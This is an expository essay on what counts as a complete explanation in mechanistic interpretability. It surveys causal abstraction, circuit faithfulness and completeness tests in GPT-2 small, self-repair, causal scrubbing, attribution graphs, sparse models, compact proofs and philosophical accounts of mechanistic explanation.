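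The tests also included untrained networks with random weights, where the most complicated maps reached more than 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a task with only two possible answers. This is the more worrying result, because an untrained network isn't carrying out the algorithm in any useful sense.

The results for language models were more extreme. Each model read a sentence in which two people, such as Juana and Kristi, find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and had to supply the name "Juana". The proposed algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order of the names. Only the larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task, yet the researchers found maps that scored 100% on models of every size before any training. The largest model began to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps, but a complicated enough map scored close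 to 100% from the start.

The score stayed at only about 50% with all three kinds of map for an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small for this case. The other results still show that a high score can come from the map, so a researcher who reports a high score needs some reason to think it came from the network.

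Geiger, Harding and Icard see a benefit in the theorem because its proof also gives a method for controlling a network through ideas that people understand, such as "the first pair matches", and for changing one of these without changing the others. On a popular account of causal explanation, this kind of control is the mark of a good explanation. They admit that the required interventions may be too complicated for anyone to find or carry out. It is also hard to count such control as an explanation, because someone who has to work out which output the algorithm requires, and then choose activations to produce it, has learned how to steer the network but not how it reaches its answers on its own.

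### An abstraction that names the wrong cause

The theorem depends on elaborate maps, but a very simple map can also mislead. Jørgensen's *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a model with two inputs, X1 and X2. An intermediate variable, X3, copies X1, and the output copies X3, so X2 has no effect on the output. The paper also assumes that the two inputs are always equal, so it considers only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1).

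The proposed algorithm is a chain of three variables, in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. If Y1 corresponds to X1, this is a fair description of the model. Jørgensen instead maps Y1 to the irrelevant input X2, Y2 to X3, and Y3 to the output. The algorithm still passes every test. On the input (0,0), for example, forcing X3 to 1 makes the output 1, and forcing Y2 to 1 makes Y3 equal to 1. So the algorithm counts as an abstraction of the model, even though it implies that X2 causes the output.

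Changing X2 alone would reveal the mistake, but that would create the input (0,1) or (1,0), which the puzzle excludes. If those inputs are allowed, the algorithm makes a false prediction. For (1,0), it starts from X2 and outputs 0, whereas the model outputs 1.

One commenter suggested stating explicitly that the explanation applies only when the two inputs are equal. Models often learn methods that work for nearly all the inputs they receive but fail on a few contrived ones, and the commenter wanted to allow explanations of this typical behaviour. Jørgensen agreed that the condition would make the predictions correct, but denied that it would make the algorithm a good explanation of how the model works, even on those two inputs.

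The condition "provided that the inputs are equal" makes the explanation complete enough to calculate the output for (0,0) and (1,1), but not to list every relevant cause, because one item on the list is still wrong. The condition is still a useful warning, because it shows where nobody has tested the explanation.

Another reader pointed out that the problem is partly unavoidable, because for any model and any set of tested inputs, one can describe a second model that behaves identically on all of them and differently on the next input. An abstraction that fits both models on the tested inputs will be wrong about at least one of them on the next. Jørgensen found this unsurprising and agreed that researchers need assumptions to rule out such cases. But his own complaint was that an abstraction can misdescribe the mechanism even on inputs that researchers have already tested.

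### Simpler maps and harder tests

Researchers can avoid the result of Sutter and colleagues by allowing only simple maps, such as rotations. A rotation can't look up the algorithm's answer for each input, so a good score is better evidence about the network. In the experiment with the largest language model, the scores for such maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complicated maps scored well throughout.

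But the restriction needs a justification, because it assumes that networks store the relevant values in a form that rotations can separate. This assumption is known as the linear representation hypothesis. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model in which anyone had found a causal variable stored non-linearly, but they mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that do store information this way. In these networks, the direction of a vector gives the symbol and its magnitude gives the symbol's position in the sequence.

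Researchers also disagree about what counts as linear. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues list this as evidence of non-linear storage, while Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the same research as finding linear features with more than one dimension. If the hypothesis is false for a given network, a researcher who tries only rotations may miss a variable. *Causal Abstraction* leaves the choice of map open partly for this reason.

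Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma and don't claim to have solved it. They compare it with an older argument about probes. A powerful probe may learn a property itself, while a weak one may miss information in the network, and researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be. Rotations aren't entirely safe either, since they sometimes scored higher than the language model's own accuracy on the task. Restricting the maps also wouldn't help with Jørgensen's puzzle, because his map only copies single values and is already as simple as a map can be.

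Testing an explanation on new inputs helps with both problems. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a child who has learned to compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If the child uses the three-step algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed with arrows. A failure would suggest that the child had learned something narrower. They cite research that applies the same idea to language models. In one task, a model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and the new examples give the price in a different currency. Finding the algorithm's variables inside the model using only linear maps helped the researchers predict whether it would get such examples right.

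Tests on new inputs also showed that some of the maps Sutter and colleagues had trained did not generalise. The maps scored low on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, so they had learned something about particular names rather than a general way of finding the intermediate variable. But new inputs reveal such a failure only if they differ from the training inputs in the relevant way. The maps that scored so well on untrained models had also passed a test on unseen sentences, and only changing the names revealed the problem. Similarly, Jørgensen's algorithm fails on the input (1,0), but it would pass any number of further tests with equal inputs.

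Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that the matching condition is necessary for saying that a network carries out an algorithm. They are inclined to think it is also sufficient for a single, precisely defined behaviour. The second claim seems too strong, since Jørgensen's algorithm meets a version of the condition on its two inputs and still misidentifies the cause. They agree that predicting behaviour in new situations requires more, including some understanding of how the system learns. They also expect that the right restrictions on maps may differ between brains and artificial networks.

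## The view that completeness is measured by how much behaviour a circuit reproduces

In causal abstraction, researchers start with an algorithm and test whether the network follows it. Another approach is to start with the network's parts. Researchers look for a circuit, switch off everything else, and measure how well the circuit still produces the behaviour. On this view, an explanation is complete to the extent that its circuit reproduces the whole network's behaviour. Completeness can then be given as a percentage, which appeals to anyone who wants to know how much work remains. But a circuit can score well while leaving out parts that the network uses.

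### A circuit for choosing between two names

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a tiny language model by current standards, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gave the right name ("Mary" here) a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 test sentences. Researchers still use the task as a test bed, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

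The circuit consists of attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head gives each earlier token a weight and takes more information from the tokens with larger weights. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. To find the important ones, Wang and colleagues replaced a head's activations with those from a sentence containing three unrelated names. They let the change reach only certain later components and measured how far the preference for "Mary" fell. Working backwards from the output, they found 26 heads, whose main jobs run in this order:

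1. Some heads respond at the second "John" and pass on the position of the first.
2. Others use this signal to make later heads give "John" less weight.
3. The name movers copy the name that still has a large weight, "Mary", to the output.

The paper says the circuit contains 1.1% of the possible parts, but this counts each head separately at every token position. The circuit includes 26 of the 144 heads, or 18%. It also leaves in place all the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the blocks of ordinary units that alternate with the attention heads. When the researchers knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, so these MLPs do something necessary that the explanation doesn't cover.

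### Three tests of a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests, all based on one score, F. A language model computes a number called a logit for each token, then converts the logits into probabilities. F is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. For the whole model, M, F was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

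To get a score for the circuit, C, the researchers replaced the activations of all the other heads with averages. They took these averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which preserved the grammatical information and removed the information about which name occurred twice. The tests are:

- Faithfulness: the circuit should do the task about as well as the whole model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
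- Completeness: the circuit and the model should still agree after researchers remove the same parts from both. For every set K of parts in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.
- Minimality: every part of the circuit should matter. For each part *v*, there should be some set K for which removing *v* as well as K makes a clear difference to the circuit's score.

An OR gate shows why a faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Suppose a network has two parts, A and B, that detect the same feature, and it outputs 1 if either part is on. The network or a circuit within it scores 1 if it detects the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The whole network scores 1, and so does a circuit containing only A, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. Removing A from both leaves the circuit with nothing, so it scores 0, while the network still has B and scores 1. This gap of 1 shows that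 the circuit is incomplete.

The same example shows why the minimality test allows other removals first. In the circuit with both parts, removing either A or B alone changes nothing, so someone who checked the parts one at a time would conclude that neither matters. But once B is gone, removing A takes the score from 1 to 0. The minimality test is needed because the whole network, treated as a circuit, would always be faithful and complete.

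### How the circuit scored

The circuit's score, a logit difference of 3.10, was 87% of the whole model's 3.56. The match looks less close in terms of relative probability, since the circuit makes "Mary" about 22 times as likely as "John", compared with 35 times for the whole model. The circuit also passed the minimality test, but this was a low bar because each head only had to change the score by at least 1% of its original value.

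The circuit did less well on the completeness test. A set of 26 heads has more than 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could try only some of them. Removing random subsets, or whole groups of heads with the same job, produced small gaps between the circuit and the model. The researchers then chose heads one at a time to make the gap as large as possible. The largest gap they found was 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score, which measures how strongly it prefers the right name. The heads in these sets came from several groups, and the researchers usually couldn't make sense of the combinations.

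Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit that left out some of the heads they had found. With a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, it matched the whole model more closely than the full circuit did. However, even removing heads at random showed that it was less complete, so judging by faithfulness alone would have meant choosing the worse explanation.

Knowing the circuit did help the researchers make the model fail. The circuit detects which name occurs twice, so they repeated the other name as well, by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two parts of the original. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added text alone didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and that they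 don't fully understand what the model does with them.

### Parts that compensate for a missing part

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The team added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. The backups resemble B in the OR gate, except that they mostly copy names only when the name movers are missing.

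McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of self-repair in a much larger, 7-billion-parameter model. They gave it 1,209 prompts that require factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output and let the later layers respond.

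For most prompts and layers, McGrath and colleagues found that a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect. This is surprising, because removing a layer's output should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. A toy model from the paper shows how it can happen. Suppose that a part *x* contributes 5 to an output, and that a later part contributes 0 if *x* is working and 5 if it isn't. The output is normally 5 + 0 = 5, and removing *x* leaves it at 0 + 5 = 5. So *x* has a direct effect of 5 but a total effect of 0.

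The real model compensates in two ways. When the researchers removed one layer of attention heads, a later attention layer often contributed more. For example, removing layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20. Late MLPs normally reduce the logit of the preferred answer, but they reduced it less when an attention layer that supported the answer was missing. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a removal test there would detect only about 30% of the drop that would have occurred without compensation.

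Ranking parts by how much damage their removal does is misleading when other parts compensate for the loss. McGrath and colleagues warn that more important components may be better protected, so a small drop in performance is weak evidence that the removed part was doing nothing. They also ask whether the layer that produced the output in the intact network is responsible for it, or the layers that would have compensated. The backup heads contributed little in the intact run, so a list of what produced that particular answer could omit them, but they are needed to predict what happens after the name mover heads fail.

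Nobody knows why networks repair themselves. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches parts of the network off. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it, though it may still contribute in GPT-2. They conjecture that training may occasionally break components by accident and so favour networks that still work without them.

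The result of a removal test also depends on what replaces the missing activation. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes three common replacements: zero, the average over a dataset, and the activation from another input (an interchange intervention). Suppose a network trained with dropout normally uses one part but switches to a backup whenever that part outputs zero. Setting the part to zero triggers the backup, so the part looks useless. Inserting its activation from another input gives the later layers a plausible but wrong value, and the output gets worse.

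Interchange interventions also have a limit. In a network that classifies sounds, Cirillo and colleagues could change the answer from "rain" to "vacuum cleaner" by replacing the output of any one of the first three MLPs. This shows that each replacement is sufficient to change the answer, but it can't show that any one of the MLPs is necessary for the change.

### Causal scrubbing and the loss recovered

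Causal scrubbing uses the same kind of replacement to test a whole hypothesis at once. The hypothesis says which parts of a network matter and what information each one carries. The test then makes every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true:

1. If the hypothesis says that a part doesn't matter, replace its activation with one from a random input.
2. If the hypothesis says that a part carries only certain information, replace its activation with one from another input for which that information is the same.
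3. Run the altered network on many inputs and see how much worse it does.

For example, suppose the claim is that a head in GPT-2 small carries only the position of the first "John". Replacing its activation with one from a sentence about Anna and Tom should then not make the model worse, as long as the repeated name first occurs in the same position. If it does, the head also carries something else.

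Researchers usually report the result as the percentage of loss recovered, where the loss is again the penalty for poor predictions. The comparison uses a baseline loss, which researchers get by shuffling the right answers so that the model's outputs are no longer matched with them. The formula is

100 × (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss).

If the baseline loss is 6, the original loss is 2 and the scrubbed loss is 3, the hypothesis recovers (6 − 3) / (6 − 2) = 75%. The score can be negative or exceed 100%, so it isn't literally the fraction of the behaviour that the hypothesis explains.

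A wrong hypothesis can score highly because the formula compares average losses. Suppose a network's loss is 1 on one input and 3 on another, and scrubbing reverses the two. The average is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss, although it is wrong about both inputs. Something similar can happen when one neuron stores two unrelated quantities that sometimes interfere. If a hypothesis treats the interference as random noise, scrubbing replaces it with interference from other inputs. The errors then occur on the wrong inputs, but the average loss stays roughly the same.

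Researchers use averages because, if a hypothesis had to predict every individual error, they would have to explain all the noise in the network, even in an untrained network that does nothing interesting. Averages are reasonable for explaining why a network usually does well, but less helpful for explaining why it failed on a particular input.

The score also doesn't guarantee that the hypothesis explains anything. A hypothesis that everything in the network matters allows no replacements, so it recovers all the loss. A table that lists the network's output for every input also recovers all the loss. The method's developers accept this, and intend causal scrubbing only to check an explanation someone already has.

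### Graphs of features, with a term for what is missing

Each part of the name-choosing circuit is a single attention head, which may be the wrong way to divide a network. Sharkey and colleagues note that individual heads and neurons often respond to several unrelated things, while whole layers seem too coarse. Many researchers therefore try to build circuits from features instead.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic do this. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate a language model's MLPs using a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active for each token. The researchers call the model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs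 a replacement model.

The replacement model is an imperfect copy. For an 18-layer test model, the best version's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. To exclude easy prompts, the researchers kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder's average error in reproducing the MLPs' outputs was about 11.5% for the test model and 21.7% for Haiku.

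To study a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's. They also fix the attention weights (how much each token takes from the others) at their values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original. This match isn't evidence for the explanation, because the researchers added whatever the transcoder missed.

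Researchers then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs, and its arrows show how much each node contributes to later ones. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying the first letter of each word, and from there to a feature for saying "DAG". An error term has arrows leading out but none leading in, so researchers cannot trace the answer back past it.

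Two scores measure how much a graph depends on error terms. The completeness score is the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from sources other than errors. Unlike the completeness test for circuits, it doesn't involve removing anything. The replacement score is stricter, and counts only the influence that researchers can trace from the prompt to the output. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, so 39% of the influence on its output began in error terms.

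A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it, which leaves out still more. A graph for another acronym had a completeness score of 0.87 with 236 nodes. The default setting kept 55 nodes and scored 0.70, and a version with 27 nodes scored 0.58. The diagrams in the paper show even less, because the researchers group similar features and omit parts they consider uninteresting.

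Since the replacement model might reach its answers differently from the original, Ameisen and colleagues also intervened on the original model. When they removed one feature and measured the effect on another, the results had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graphs' predictions, where 1 would mean that the graphs ranked all the effects correctly. When they made the same changes in both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged considerably over the following layers.

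The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to particular words, because the attention weights are held fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku writes "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but omits the interesting part, which is that the model attended to that word because the word before it was "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless". Error terms can leave gaps too. When a request for malware was written with scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused it, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the features behind the refusal.

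Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps, which is a fair description. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from several organisations report that others have since reproduced many of the findings on smaller models. For instance, when Gemma-2-2B has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph shows a path through features for Texas to "Austin", and shortcuts directly from Dallas to Austin. They also report that in many cases there are too many error terms to trace the important circuits.

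They also point out that an attribution graph records how a model handled one prompt and doesn't directly show its general method. Attribution graphs for addition, for example, show separate features for combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The graphs don't obviously show the rotation method that other researchers found in language models, but Ameisen and colleagues think these features are essentially more and less precise versions of that method. If so, the graphs can account for individual sums without making it obvious that a single principle connects them.

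### Networks trained to have small circuits

OpenAI has tried to avoid some of these difficulties by training models that are easier to analyse. In the models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), training forces most of the weights to zero, so each unit has only a few connections. The researchers compared these sparse models with ordinary, dense ones that predicted text about equally well. For each of several simple tasks, they cut each model down to the smallest circuit that could do the task. On average, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

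They also ran the test in reverse, removing the circuit and keeping the rest of the network, and the models did much worse on the tasks. In the OR gate, a circuit containing only A would fail this test, because the network would still have B. But removing the whole circuit is only one of the many removals that Wang and colleagues' completeness test requires. Their own circuit passed when they removed whole groups of heads, and failed only when they searched for combinations of heads that would make it fail.

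Researchers could make the circuits as accurate as they liked by including more connections, so the results don't give a fixed percentage of behaviour that remains unexplained. For a given task, they have to choose between a small circuit and an exact one. The larger gap is between these sparse models and the dense models people use. To connect them, the researchers trained sparse models together with "bridges", which convert a dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back.

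*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks for explanations of single weights in a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models made sense individually, far more than in the dense models.

The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, and concludes that a large fraction of the parameters in sparse models can be explained. That is true, but most of the weights in these models are zero, so a network could score well on this measure even if nobody understood its nonzero weights. The paper notes that one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each, so explaining what it does in one task may leave its other roles unexplained.

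### Explanations that shorten a proof

Averages can hide errors, and researchers can remove only some of the possible combinations of parts. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that covers every input. The test is whether an explanation helps prove that a network is accurate. Researchers can always prove this by running the network on every possible input, but that proof is extremely long. A correct explanation should allow a shorter proof, because it shows which inputs the network handles in the same way and which details don't matter.

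Researchers trained 151 small networks to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Each network has no MLPs and a single attention head, which gives larger numbers more attention and copies the numbers it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4, so a 60 gets about 12 times as much as a 58 and dominates the output. All 151 networks used this method, although equally accurate networks can have different circuits.

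A proof gives a lower bound, meaning an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by the number of calculations needed to check it. These are four of the 102 proof strategies they tried, with the bounds averaged over all the networks:

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
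| Use the separate pathways to check fewer inputs | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Also use the rule that larger numbers get more attention | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst-case estimates | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The proof in the second row needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Take the input 12, 3, 60, 58. If the network is right whenever 12 is the only number present besides 60 and 58, and also whenever 3 is, it must be right when both are present. This follows from how the head averages the numbers it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly affects these networks, so the proof can assume the worst order. Using this understanding makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

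The shorter proofs replace parts of the network with simple rules, such as the rule that attention depends only on a number's size. Where a rule isn't exact, the proof has to assume that the error does as much harm as possible, so a hypothesis can't do well merely because its errors happen to cancel out. By contrast, Wang and colleagues filled in the parts outside their circuit with averages, and causal scrubbing uses values from random inputs.

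The 70.2% in the third row is the accuracy that the proof guarantees, not the share of the networks' behaviour that the rule explains. The networks are right 99.92% of the time, but someone who relied only on this proof couldn't rule out failure on the remaining 29.8% of inputs. The last two rows describe proofs of about the same length, based on the same understanding of the networks. One guarantees twice the accuracy of the other because it uses a better way of estimating the worst case for a sum, so the result depends partly on the mathematician's skill.

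Some evidence also suggests that the bound reflects how well an explanation fits. Among proofs of the same type that treat attention as depending only on a number's size, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that followed this rule more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the approach for assessing any explanation of a network's mechanism, because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. Running the network on every input gives the best possible guarantee, but it gets no credit for simplicity and requires no understanding of the network.

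Small errors can accumulate in such a proof. The rule about attention is nearly exact for these networks. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each of the tables of weights behind it separately, and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. If they are right, a large network might follow a simple method and still have no short proof that it works. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases, but these could again miss rare failures.

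## The view that completeness depends on the question asked

Wang and colleagues scored their circuit in GPT-2 small on how much more strongly the model predicted "Mary" than "John". Even a perfect score would not have explained why the model produced a name instead of "them" or "the". Some philosophers of science would not consider this a flaw, because they think an explanation can be called complete or incomplete only once someone has specified what it should explain.

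### Every cause, or every relevant cause

Philosophers have long distinguished everything that caused an event from what people mention when they explain it. Peter Railton called the full account, with every step and the laws connecting the steps, the ideal explanatory text. Nobody could write one out, and he thought ordinary explanations work by giving some of the information it would contain. David Lewis similarly thought that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The causal history of one word from GPT-2 includes every multiplication in the forward pass, the whole of training, the people who wrote the training text and the person who typed the prompt.

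If a complete explanation means the full text, then no real explanation is complete, and we can't use the standard to tell finished research from unfinished. The standard also invites the objection that critics make to mechanistic explanation, which is that its defenders think more details always make an explanation better, when scientists in fact leave most details out. The philosopher Carl Craver, one of its defenders, rejects this charge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he accepts that an "ideally complete" explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons for omitting details.

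One defence of leaving out details is that many of them are irrelevant to what people want explained, so adding them doesn't improve the explanation. Practical reasons are a weaker defence, because they suggest that the longer explanation would still be better for anyone with the patience to read it.

Leaving out a detail can add information. "Any network with exactly these 200,000 weights will answer 13 to 55 + 71" covers one network, while "Any network that adds by rotating, at enough frequencies, will answer 13" covers all five that Nanda and colleagues trained, and others that nobody has trained yet. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, makes the related point that a mechanistic model of something many systems do must be abstract enough to fit them all. So even an ideal explanation of why the five networks agree would leave out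 the weights that differ between them.

### Three questions about one word

Suppose GPT-2 small is given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and outputs "Mary". People could ask why it produced this word rather than another, how it produced the word, or why training led it to produce the word that way.

The answer to the first question depends on which word "Mary" is compared with. The model prefers "Mary" to "John" because the prompt mentions John twice, but this does not explain why it prefers "Mary" to "them", since repeating John's name does nothing to favour names over pronouns. A measurement can register one contrast and miss the other. Suppose the logits start at 0 for both names and 4 for "them". One part of the network adds 6 to both names, and another adds 3 to "Mary" alone, so the totals are 9 for "Mary", 6 for "John" and 4 for "them". If a researcher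 removes the first part, the totals become 3, 0 and 4, and the model prefers "them". But "Mary" is still 3 ahead of "John", so a score that compares only the two names would not change.

Explaining how the network produced "Mary" requires describing the steps between the prompt and the output. Wang and colleagues' account of their circuit does this for the choice between the names. The account has gaps, but it is far more detailed than the remark that the prompt mentions John twice. Someone who only wanted to know which word in the prompt to change wouldn't need any of it.

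A full list of the heads and their jobs would not explain why training produced them. A parallel question in psychology, from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is how children develop the capacity to recall past episodes. An answer would cite the main influences on a child's development, which someone could know without knowing how recall works in an adult. The same is true of networks. Nanda and colleagues could partly explain why their network ended up with only the rotation method, but nobody can yet explain why GPT-2 has backup heads.

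### Which causes, parts and levels count

Advice to include only the relevant causes is useful if people can tell which ones those are. Franklin-Hall argues that the philosophers who defend mechanistic explanation haven't told them. Her example is a neuron that releases neurotransmitters, which are chemical signals, at one end when it receives them at the other. The textbook explanation describes channels in the cell membrane that open one after another, so that an electrical change travels along the cell. She then constructs some bad explanations that also describe organised parts and correctly link the input to the output:

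- One cites a slight vibration of the membrane, which always follows the arrival of the chemicals but has no effect on anything later.
- Another divides the neuron into quarters. The first quarter changes state, which changes the second, and so on until the last one releases the chemicals.
- Another describes the movements of all the atoms.

Interventions can rule out the vibration, just as forcing values showed that the copy of a hidden unit in the exclusive-or network was idle. Franklin-Hall thinks it reasonable for mechanists to define causes by what happens under interventions. But they borrowed that definition, so she looks for their own contribution in what they say about parts and levels.

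Quarters of neurons are harder to exclude. Craver proposes that a part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part can change what the whole does and changing the input to the whole can change what the part does. A quarter of a neuron passes both tests. Scientists can also detect its properties with ordinary instruments, and the properties that matter for passing the signal on are as stable as the neuron's behaviour. Mechanists could accept whichever parts scientists use, but Franklin-Hall objects that they would then be describing scientists' choices without explaining why those choices are good.

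One could do the same with GPT-2 small by dividing its 12 layers into four blocks of three. Changing a block's output can change the answer, and changing the names in the prompt changes what each block does. The explanation that the prompt affects the first block, which affects the second, and so on to the answer, is true but almost useless. It still counts as an answer to "Why 'Mary' rather than 'John'?", because every block would have behaved differently if the prompt had repeated Mary's name instead. More specific questions are better at ruling it out. The four-block explanation gives no answer to what will happen when the name movers are missing, while an account in terms of heads at least gives one that researchers can test.

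Mechanists usually recommend explaining a behaviour by the parts one level down, which raises the problem of why to stop there. Franklin-Hall argues that if opening a black box improves an explanation, then opening the parts inside it should improve the explanation further, unless mechanists can say what is gained by stopping, or at least that nothing is lost. A reductionist can say that textbooks stop early because human minds are limited. James Woodward answers that lower-level details become irrelevant once the right higher-level facts are fixed, but mechanists still have to say which facts those are. Franklin-Hall thinks the problem leaves the mechanists' account incomplete but doesn't refute mechanistic explanation.

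### Standards within interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi state a standard specifically for neural networks. To count as mechanistic interpretability, they say, an explanation must meet four conditions:

- **Model-level.** It explains the network itself, leaving aside the larger system that picks tokens, uses tools or combines several models.
- **Ontic.** It refers to things that are really there, as opposed to an idealisation that merely helps people to predict the network.
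- **Causal-mechanistic.** It follows a continuous chain from cause to effect, with no unexplained gaps. A correlation, a purpose or a general law is not enough.
- **Falsifiable.** Evidence could show that it is wrong.

The first condition excludes some questions. GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a much higher probability than "John", but a program that samples words from these probabilities will occasionally write "John". An explanation of the model can account for those probabilities, but not for why the program wrote "John" on a particular occasion, because that depended on the random draw. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explaining a model may not be enough to explain a system built around it, especially one with many interacting agents.

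The causal-mechanistic condition is much harder to meet. Anthropic's attribution graphs fail it wherever an error term feeds into the answer, and the name-choosing circuit fails it because nobody has explained what its MLPs do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation to give the same outputs as the network and its steps to match the network's activations at each layer. On a strict reading, even the three-step algorithm for comparing pairs fails, because nothing in it corresponds to the second hidden layer. That standard seems too strict for anyone who only wants to know what happens when the two comparisons change.

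However, they think different people need different explanations. They quote a saying that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and add that people must also choose how to measure precision. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly needs only a coarse explanation, while someone who must guarantee the safety of a critical system needs a finer one. The most precise explanation possible would include a lot of noise. The best explanation also depends on the concepts people already have. So how much an explanation should contain, and in what terms, depends on a person's purposes and concepts, but whether it is true still depends on the facts about the network.

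Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. They criticise the metaphor of "carving neural networks at their joints", which suggests that a network has natural divisions regardless of the question being asked. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which is the true level. Likewise, researchers who want to control a network's outputs may need different divisions from those who want to understand how it generalises. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by how well it matches the network's "real" structure.

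This explains why nobody has to choose between heads and features once and for all. It gives less reason to reject the division into four blocks of layers. Replacing the last block's entire output with the values from another prompt always makes GPT-2 give the other prompt's answer. A researcher who cared only about controlling the output would therefore have no reason to reject the blocks, so the goal has to be more specific to give a reason for preferring one division over another.

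Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, worry that researchers who follow what they call a divide-and-conquer strategy will answer many narrow questions and still not know how a system works. One of their examples is CLIP, a model trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. When people stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the influential parts of an image can answer "Why 'phone' rather than 'apple'?" by pointing to the label, but it can't explain why CLIP relied on the writing instead of the fruit. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond both to images and to text, which made it easy to predict how CLIP would treat other labelled objects.

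Kästner and Crook think safety often requires this kind of knowledge, because developers can't test every input before people start using a system. They quote a draft of the European Union's AI Act, which would have required the people overseeing a high-risk system to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations. But they don't think a full explanation has to go "all the way down" to the parameters. They describe research by Chris Olah and others on a curve-detecting circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters across five layers, but its method takes only a few sentences to describe. Simple edge detectors combine into lines and early curves, which then combine into full curves. One of the researchers used this description to set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, and the new detector responded to images much as the trained one did.

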